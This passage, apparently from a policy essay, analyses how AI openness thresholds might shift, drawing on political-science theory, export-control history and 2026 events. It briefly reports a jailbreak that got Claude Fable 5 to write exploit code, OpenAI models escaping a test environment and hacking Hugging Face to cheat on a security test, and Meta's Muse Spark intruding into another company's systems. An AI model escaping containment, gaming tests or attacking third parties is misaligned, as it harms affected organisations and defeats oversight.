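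### What groups do when they expect to lose power

The political scientist Terry Moe asked how a group in power behaves if it foresees losing control of an agency it creates. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) quotes his answer at length. The group doesn't own the agency, and its opponents may later have every legal right to wreck it. So it writes a detailed law with "rigid constraints on the agency's mandate and decision procedures". It also staffs the agency with professionals who will defend their independence, limits political oversight, places the agency in a friendly part of the government and gives the courts a larger role.

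The constraints that protect the group also bind it, and they leave it with an agency that nobody would design on technical grounds. Opponents strong enough to demand a compromise add obstacles of their own. *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, on adambrown.info, quotes Moe's example of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. Labour unions, unsure how long their influence would last, burdened it with clumsy provisions meant to force it to act. Business groups got its powers split among several bodies.

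Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 fits Moe's description in at least one respect. It would require the Commerce Department to go to court before it could stop a model. That would be an odd choice for anyone who wanted a safety regulator to act quickly, but it makes sense for a company that doesn't know who will run the department in ten years.

Given Moe's argument, supporters of open weights should also ask what the drafters of a threshold would want to protect. Advocates who get a safety law passed during a brief period of public alarm will mostly fear that a later government will raise the threshold until the law covers nothing. They have good reason to make raising it difficult but much less reason to make lowering it difficult, even if they sincerely intend to leave smaller models free. A fixed number guards against both changes. A clause that allowed the agency to lower the number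 but never raise it would protect the restriction but not the promise to developers.

How long such laws last depends on the country. In the United States, a bill can fail at so many points that, in Moe's view, any that passes is likely to stay law. A parliamentary government with a secure majority can easily pass a new law, so earlier governments gain little by writing rigid ones.

De Figueiredo's contribution is to treat political uncertainty as a variable. In his model, two groups with opposed aims take turns in power at random, and each can dismantle the other's programmes or leave them alone. If one group nearly always wins, it has little to fear from retaliation. The weaker group knows this, so it alone insulates its programmes when it gets a turn. If the odds are closer to even, both groups have reason to fear retaliation and can sustain a truce in more circumstances. Greater uncertainty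 can therefore make policy more stable, contrary to what earlier writers had assumed, although it can also lead both groups to insulate everything.

In a truce over an openness threshold, each side would leave a middling number alone because it expected the other to do the same. This works only if the two sides are recognisable and lasting. In 2026 they were neither, since the Obernolte–Trahan draft and the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill were both bipartisan. Bipartisanship may help a law pass, but it leaves a developer guessing which future coalition would want to change the threshold, let alone how likely that coalition is to win.

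### Does the first law make the next one likelier?

So far the chance of keeping the threshold has not depended on what the first law did. Many critics of AI regulation believe that passing a modest law itself leads to a severe one. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, described the structure of such slippery-slope arguments in 1985. Someone making one may accept that the present decision, the "instant case", is tolerable, but object that it will lead to an intolerable decision later, the "danger case".

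Legislators who pass the modest law can't guarantee that the severe one will be refused, because turnover means that other people will make the later decision. A voter who trusts today's legislature completely can therefore still worry about what it is making easier for the next one. Rizzo and Whitman add in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that, for the argument to hold, the first step only has to make the later decision more likely, not inevitable or even very likely.

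Anyone who says this needs to explain how it happens. The fullest catalogue of ways it could is *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) by Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. The paper examines several ways one decision can lead to another, and three of them apply readily to thresholds.

A first law can make the next one cheaper. Suppose a legislature values testing mid-sized models at 30 but would have to spend 100 on laboratories, staff and reporting systems. It would vote no. If those were already in place because of an earlier law on the largest models, adding mid-sized ones might cost 10, and the legislature would vote yes without having changed its opinions. In *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, Volokh advises decision-makers to ask in advance how a proposal would change the cost of later ones. A compute threshold could lower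 that cost a lot, because extending the law may only require changing a number.

Laws can also change what people believe. Many people infer from a rule's existence that the reasons for it are probably sound, and may then accept other rules that rest on the same reasons. But Volokh stresses in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that this effect depends on the justification people perceive, which may differ from the one the drafters intended. Suppose a law requires tests only for the most capable models. If the public remembers it as the law against dangerous open models, lowering the threshold will seem like extending a good policy. The same effect will protect smaller models if people remember that the law declared everything below the threshold acceptable. Advocates who want their promise to last therefore have a practical reason to describe the law in the second way, even after it passes.

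The third mechanism is tolerance of small changes. Few people would fight a halving of the threshold, but seven halvings would take it from 10^26 to below 10^24 FLOP. Vague wording makes this easier. Volokh, in *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, observes that legal rules are often unavoidably vague at the margins. A capability threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An agency could decide that "real help" with a weapon includes summarising published papers, then that it includes explaining them, without announcing a new threshold.

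None of this proves that a modest AI law would lead to a severe one. The chance of a severe restriction with the modest law should be compared with the chance without it, which isn't zero. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 relied on export controls, so officials didn't need an AI safety law to cut off access to a model. A legislature that had never regulated AI might also react more harshly to a first disaster than one with a working agency and some experience. The argument from cost seems the most solid of the three, because it assumes only that legislators are more likely to adopt a policy when it costs less. The argument from attitudes could support either conclusion, and small changes escape notice only if the groups that would lose by them aren't paying attention.

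The fear that a modest law will lead to a severe one has consequences even if it is mistaken. Volokh's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* describes a case in which the modest law would be best for society, but some people who support it in principle oppose it because they expect the severe one to follow. An open-weight developer who would otherwise accept mandatory tests for models that can help make a pathogen may fight the tests for this reason. Assurances from today's advocates won't change the developer's mind, because the developer is worried about what future regulators will do.

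### The governor who disagreed with the line

California's SB 1047 shows how soon those other people can appear. The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 FLOP to train, and to modified versions that cost $10 million or more to modify, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, stressed these limits in defending it because they would exempt most smaller start-ups. Safety groups had helped write the bill, which put the conditional promise into legislative form.

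Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting to the limits that Wiener had offered as reassurance. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, so a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought the bill too strict on large models, because it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" a large system performed, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

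A law that met both objections would cover some small models and exempt some uses of large ones. Newsom proposed no such law and didn't mention open weights. But he rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". That last remark offers little reassurance to a company whose project has to survive five terms. He also announced that several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, would direct an analysis of leading models' risks and capabilities, which brought in people who hadn't drafted the bill.

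The veto is limited evidence of how a later regulator would treat the threshold. It left developers freer than the bill would have. Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, as the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes, and the argument that the bill missed the real dangers would have suited a governor who wanted to please the industry without seeming careless about safety. He may never have wanted to regulate a small model. He was also in office while the sponsors were still negotiating, so he was not strictly a successor. Still, Newsom and Wiener belonged to the same party, were considering the same bill and both said they feared a catastrophe, yet they couldn't agree on which models the law should cover. A governor who takes office ten years later may have even less in common with the people who set the threshold.

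## In which direction have regulatory thresholds moved in the past?

Numerical limits that the United States has put on computers, chips and cash deposits, some of them for decades, have moved in both directions, though many critics of AI regulation expect thresholds to get stricter once they exist. Officials have raised some of these limits many times, lowered others, and left one alone until inflation had made it about seven times stricter.

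Whether a threshold has loosened or tightened depends on how both the number and the things it covers have changed. If officials double a limit on computer speed while typical computers become four times faster, the limit covers more computers than before.

### Supercomputers

Fast computers can help a country simulate nuclear tests, so the United States has long controlled their export. In the 1990s it required a licence to export machines above a speed limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress's research service, traced the history of that limit.

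| Year of change | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | President |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | George H. W. Bush |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Clinton |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Clinton |
| 1999 | 12,300 | Clinton |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Clinton |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Clinton |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clinton |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | George W. Bush |

The figures from 1996 onward are for "Tier 3", a group of riskier countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers there faced lower limits until 2000. Regulators usually raised the limits because computers had improved and foreign companies could sell them too. In *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), for example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration explained the increase to 28,000 by citing "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry".

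The table leaves out one clear tightening. In April 1997 an advocacy group, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, proposed to a House subcommittee requiring a licence to export any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. At the time, companies could ship machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to anyone there who claimed to be a civilian with a civilian use, and federal investigators suspected that some had gone to nuclear weapon design sites in Russia and China. The proposal passed the House and failed in the Senate, both by large margins, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. The two chambers settled on a weaker version in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. President Clinton signed the act on 18 November 1997, although his administration had opposed the provision.

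Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce passed the notice to four other agencies, and if any of the five objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The president could change the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security.

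The act was stricter about the list of countries. The president could add a country at once, but could remove one only after a report and 120 days, and couldn't remove China, Russia, India, Israel or Pakistan at all. This fits Moe's argument, since the people who wanted the restriction made it harder to undo than to extend.

The waiting period delayed the increases but did not stop them. Clinton reported to Congress on 26 July 1999 that the notice level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, effective about 180 days later according to the Federal Register. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000. President Bush announced the increase to 190,000 MTOPS on 2 January 2002, and it took effect on 5 March.

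The required reports didn't restrain presidents much either. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a review by Congress's auditors, traces the 2002 increase to a letter from a coalition of computer companies. The president's report predicted that servers running at about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the report named as makers and found that only Unisys was producing such a server as of May. Commerce officials said they hadn't formally studied foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally. The report also said little about military uses, which the law required it to address, and GAO had found similar gaps in earlier reports. Commerce rejected the criticism. The State Department conceded several shortcomings but argued that the controls no longer worked, because buyers could link smaller machines together.

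GAO counted seven revisions since 1993 to the limit on how powerful a computer could be exported without a licence, and a nearly thousandfold increase in that limit. Part of the increase only kept pace with technology. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), so a company would have needed a licence to export an ordinary one under the 1992 limit. But the 2002 increase put the limit above what most manufacturers were selling, so the rules also became looser in practice. An agency that grows close to the industry it regulates may raise a threshold faster than the evidence supports, and that seems to have happened here.

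The Wisconsin Project's number lasted little more than two years, but the procedure for changing it has lasted much longer. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that procedure. Obama used it to notify Congress of a new level of 3.0 weighted teraflops, in a report that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that now runs export controls, dates to 7 February 2011. The procedure is still in the U.S. Code, under *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers*. The advocates of 1997 got a threshold into law but couldn't keep it there, although it moved toward looser controls, whereas open-weight developers fear tighter ones.

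Weighted teraflops replaced MTOPS in 2006. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula inflated the scores of processors that worked with short numbers, and the new one let officials target the specialised machines that mattered most for security. Changing the unit can therefore move a threshold too, and it is harder to notice than changing the number. The same could happen with training compute, because developers increasingly train models with short numbers and a regulator may count those operations differently.

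### AI chips

Export controls on AI chips first tightened in October 2022, when the Biden administration required licences to export the most powerful ones to China. The rule covered chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded with versions for China that were almost as fast but had slower connections between chips.

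A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule. It dropped the condition about connections, so a chip that scored 4,800 needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data. It also covered some chips with lower scores if their performance per unit of area was high enough. These changes tightened the rule even though the 4,800 figure stayed the same. The same administration wrote both rules and presented the second as closing gaps in the first.

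Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China anyway, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials informed the company directly and published no new numerical limit. The Commerce Department used the same method in its June 2026 order against Anthropic (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and commitments. In July it said the government had assured it that it would receive licences.

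This episode most resembles what an open-weight developer fears. Nvidia learned where the limit was, spent money on a chip that stayed within it, and then found that it needed a licence anyway. The officials who demanded the licence were not the ones who had set the limit in 2023. They may have had good security reasons, and they reversed their decision within about three months. But Nvidia already had the stock, and there was no other obvious buyer for a chip it had weakened specifically for China.

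The next changes favoured exporters. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for this for months. In January 2026 the Commerce Department put the change into a rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials would consider applications for the H200 and less advanced chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. The threshold for needing a licence stayed the same, but exporters of chips above it had a much better chance of getting one.

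It is harder to tell how much this changed in practice. Records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) show that officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November its interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them.

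That same month the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, because Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad and so using chips they couldn't import. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) describes a rule that requires licences for chips going to data centres that could supply substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need licences. Unless officials approve more, covered customers may use chips with a combined score of up to 12 million at one data centre or across linked ones. An H200 scores just under 16,000 on this scale, so the cap allows roughly 760 of them.

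The department announced this rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Officials used a 2018 export control law to skip the usual advance notice and public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain licences. By contrast, Clinton had to wait about six months to raise the notice level for computers in 1999. Officials had an obvious reason to act quickly here, since a long warning would have let buyers stock up. But the case also shows that present export law sometimes lets officials restrict something within days.

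### Ten thousand dollars in cash

American banks have to report cash transactions that exceed $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set this threshold by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that a threshold with the same purchasing power would have been about $72,880 in 2023. By then, $10,000 was worth less than $1,400 in 1972 prices, so inflation had extended the rule to much smaller transactions without any official deciding to do so.

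GAO found the number of reports had risen about 62% since fiscal 2002 and thought inflation might be part of the reason. The extra reports don't seem to have been very useful. Orrick (2026), a law firm, summarises a June 2026 letter in which lawmakers asked FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, to raise the threshold. They cited GAO's finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of the reports.

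Prices rose by an average of about 4% a year over this period, too little in any one year to prompt a bank to campaign. Over five decades, inflation halved the threshold's real value nearly three times. Volokh's worry about small changes usually involves someone who makes them, but here inflation lowered the threshold without anyone deciding to.

Correcting the threshold for inflation, however, requires a decision. PolicyRisk's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* describes a bill that would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The bill is in committee, and even that increase would restore less than half of the threshold's original value. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that in July 2026 members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director to act, and she replied that senior Treasury officials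 might take steps.

FinCEN and the Federal Reserve tried to tighten a related threshold openly by proposing to lower the amount at which banks must keep records of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. They withdrew the proposal on 9 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The threshold remains $3,000, and inflation will continue to lower its real value.

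### What inflation does to a compute threshold

Inflation took 51 years to make the cash threshold seven times stricter. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps doubling every six months, a fixed compute threshold will fall by the same factor relative to those runs in about 17 months.

Suppose a group of universities trains its best open-weight model with 10^24 operations, when the regulatory threshold is 10^26. The group is a hundred times below the threshold and has good reason to believe the law is meant for other developers. But if its training runs grow as fast as everyone else's, it will cross the threshold in about three years and four months, which is less than one presidential term. This would happen even if the legislators who promised to leave small developers alone, or their successors, never changed the law.

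The parallel between the cash-reporting threshold and a compute threshold is imperfect, because a $10,000 deposit is a smaller transaction than it was in 1972 and no more useful to a drug dealer, whereas 10^26 operations produce a more capable model as algorithms improve. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes looser over time if "dangerous" means able to help someone build a biological weapon, but stricter if it means close to the frontier. The conditional promise doesn't specify which meaning applies.

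The history of computer export limits shows that officials can keep raising a threshold as technology outgrows it, but cash reporting shows that they may not. The difference probably depends partly on who was losing money and how fast. A computer maker that couldn't get a licence lost the whole sale, perhaps to a foreign rival, and its ordinary products could reach the limit within a few years, whereas a bank only had to fill in another form. Open-weight developers are more like the computer makers, because their technology grows quickly and they have foreign rivals. They also have powerful allies, judging by the companies that signed the July 2026 letter. That may be enough to get a compute threshold raised, though a university laboratory would be relying on Microsoft and Nvidia to want the same threshold it does.

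### The 10^26 line

The first US threshold for AI models themselves didn't last long. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order left developers free to release their models. It also directed the Commerce Department to define the reporting conditions and keep updating them, so the thresholds were provisional from the start.

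The Commerce Department never changed the threshold. Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later, he issued an order that described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. An election therefore removed the threshold, whereas a developer in 2023 might have worried that an agency would lower it.

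Biden's officials had set another threshold in January 2025, in their last days in office. Their AI Diffusion Rule set worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips and introduced the first US export controls on the weights of AI models. The officials reasoned in the Federal Register (2025) that models might keep improving as developers increased their scale and efficiency. The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted open-weight models of any size. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a foreign data centre, but not to publish the same weights openly.

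According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it blamed for burdening American companies and harming relations with other countries. A year later, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still referred to a "non-enforcement policy" on the rule's licence requirements. This suggests that officials had stopped enforcing the requirements without formally removing them. If so, a later administration might be able to bring them back with little effort.

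The rollback also left exporters unsure for a year whether they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. CMTradeLaw's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that they did, because that requirement dated from 2023 and the rollback hadn't changed it.

The Diffusion Rule was more generous to open-weight developers than the conditional promise, since it exempted open models whether or not they were dangerous. But the officials who issued it were about to leave office. Their successors did not object to the exemption, but it ended when they dropped the restriction on closed weights to which it was attached. Open models stayed as free as before, though developers lost a written exemption they could have cited in July 2026, when officials were considering action against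 Chinese open-weight models.

### Who moved the line

| Threshold | Change | Who was responsible | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports | Limit rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, 1992–2002 | Clinton, then George W. Bush | Looser |
| Computer exports | Notice above 2,000 MTOPS, 1997 | Congress, against Clinton's wishes | Stricter |
| AI chips | More chips covered, October 2023 | The administration that wrote the first rule | Stricter |
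| H20 chip | Licence demanded, then promised, 2025 | The next administration | Stricter, then looser |
| H200 chip | Case-by-case review, January 2026 | The same administration | Looser |
| Chips in foreign data centres | New licence requirements, November 2026 | The same administration | Stricter |
| Cash reports | $10,000 since 1972 | Nobody | Stricter |
| Reports on AI models | 10^26 line revoked, January 2025 | A new president | Looser |
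| Closed model weights | Diffusion Rule dropped, May 2025 | A new administration | Looser |

Thresholds have moved in both directions, and often the people who moved them were not the people who set them. The cases in the table are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how likely the next threshold is to tighten. They are also all American, and most are export controls, which presidents can change more easily than an ordinary statute.

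The cases where regulators loosened a threshold offer developers only limited comfort. A developer whose model is already below the threshold gains little except room to grow when it rises, but may lose a whole investment when it falls. The US government promised Nvidia licences for its H20 chips within about three months of restricting them, but by then Nvidia had already told investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

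## What happens to the threshold in a crisis?

In an emergency, officials may not need to change the openness threshold, because an older law may let them act against a model directly. The US government did this in June 2026, when it cut off two of Anthropic's models three days after their launch. No AI law set a threshold for these models, and officials didn't announce one.

### Eighteen days in June

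Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which the company considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to block such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

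David Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks says that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says that the jailbreak exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

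At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company had to block access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company thought that applying the same standard to its competitors would stop nearly all new releases of leading models.

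Anthropic then tried Amazon's technique on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers tried both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

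On 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports.

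OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and delayed the full launch at the government's request, without needing a letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, as it had for Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. In such a letter, the department confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published rule or public comment. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

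The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but restricted people from every foreign country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither settles whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model. Fable 5 users receive text but not the weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the rules didn't already cover it.

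The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Although a court might well have struck them down, the controls had kept a product off the market for 18 days.

Writing the conditional promise into law wouldn't have helped. Suppose that in May 2026 Congress had exempted every model below a capability threshold from AI safety rules, and that Fable 5 had been below it. The Commerce Department would still have had its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. To keep the promise, Congress would have had to limit those powers too, along with any others an official might find in an emergency.

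A letter to one company may also lead to restrictions on others. The department often sends such letters before it adopts wider, public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

### Would the same letter work on open weights?

Export controls would in one respect work better on open weights than on hosted models. Rozenshtein considers weights "the cleanest fit" for these controls because they are the technology itself, whereas a hosted model only sends out answers. If the department told an American company that it needed a licence to give a model's weights to any foreign national, the company couldn't publish them, because anyone in the world can use a public download link.

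But the letter would have to arrive before the model is published. Export rules make an exception for software that is already widely available, and a restriction would do little good by then. Reddie notes that the previous administration exempted open-weight models from its licence requirement for weights because nobody could contain their distribution after publication. An official worried about an open-weight model therefore has a reason to act early, when she has the least evidence about how people will use it.

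An open-weight developer would also find it harder to get the restriction lifted. Anthropic added a filter and promised to watch for misuse, but someone who publishes weights can't do either in a way that lasts. The order restricting Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A similar order for an open-weight model might never end if officials insisted on the terms Anthropic accepted.

American officials have little power over foreign developers. They can't order Moonshot to keep its weights private, though they can pressure the American companies that host or use those weights. The government considered doing this in July.

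### Kimi K3

A year earlier, the Trump administration had been encouraging open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers and recommended that the government support open models. Officials had strategic reasons, since foreign companies that build on American models are less likely to depend on Chinese ones. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) notes that Washington sees advanced open-weight models as having "geostrategic value".

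Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world overall, and it came first in another independent ranking of models for building websites.

US officials reacted before the weights were released. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of copying American models through large-scale, covert distillation. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", as were additions to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the administration was also reportedly considering an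 executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

These ideas predate the crisis. Parts of the administration had already tried to bring in de facto bans on foreign open models, according to an Axios report cited in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. An Axios source quoted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said that leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for a ban every three to five months. Kimi K3 gave people who already wanted restrictions a better opportunity to get them.

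The officials were mainly complaining about theft, while the conditional promise is about danger. Whether a model was distilled doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. If the government had banned Chinese models as stolen goods, it would have restricted many that no safety test would have caught, and an advocate who had promised to leave harmless models alone would have had no say in the decision. Some experts also doubted that the accusation mattered much. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which would have gained from a ban, didn't think distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was.

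An incident that month gave opponents of a ban a useful example. Closed OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

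### What the government did by December

By early December 2026, the American government had not adopted a general ban on open-weight models, or on Chinese ones. Uren wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List over distillation. It had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

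Open-weight developers seem to have escaped the scrutiny that closed ones faced. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which companies could show leading models to the government for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. By August the administration was running a voluntary safety review programme. Mark MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, though the administration has published little about the programme. He attributes this omission partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, against restrictions officials had floated in July.

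MacCarthy thinks a ban would be a terrible idea but that the campaign went too far. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less than the one before. Officials could test what the model can do without its safeguards. Some people say testing is pointless when users can strip out the safeguards, but that is an argument only against testing the safeguards themselves.

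The exemption is also less valuable than it looks. The reviews are "voluntary in name only", in MacCarthy's words, because the government can threaten export controls against a company that refuses. In an emergency, a company whose model has passed can at least tell officials that the government examined it, but an open-weight developer outside the programme will have no such evidence.

The government has restricted Chinese models mainly through its own purchasing. Sharma notes that a true ban on downloads may be unlawful, and that every limit Congress had enacted by September applied only to systems and contracts the government controls.

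| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Annual defence law, December 2025 | DeepSeek's models on Pentagon systems | Enacted |
| Senate defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Pentagon use of models from ten or more Chinese developers, and of models derived from them | Proposed |
| China FIREWALL Act, October 2026 | Use by any federal agency, including software built on Chinese models | Introduced |
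| House report, November 2026 | Federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions | Recommended |

Each proposal goes further than the law of 2025. Under the FIREWALL Act, an American start-up that built its product on a Chinese model could lose every federal customer, even if the model was small and harmless. These measures apply according to who made a model and who uses it, so no openness threshold, in compute or capability, would protect the start-up.

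American open-weight developers have mostly gained from the same politics. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026). The House report, described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), also recommends an American open-weight initiative. Anthropic said in October that new defences against distillation had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that copiers could extract, and Sacks suggested that such measures made government action less urgent.

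The supply of open models may still shrink. Chinese companies publish most of the best ones, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes how the November chip rule and American companies' defences are closing off methods the Chinese companies relied on. A developer who builds on Chinese weights could lose the next version even if no government restricts its release.

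### Alexander's forecast

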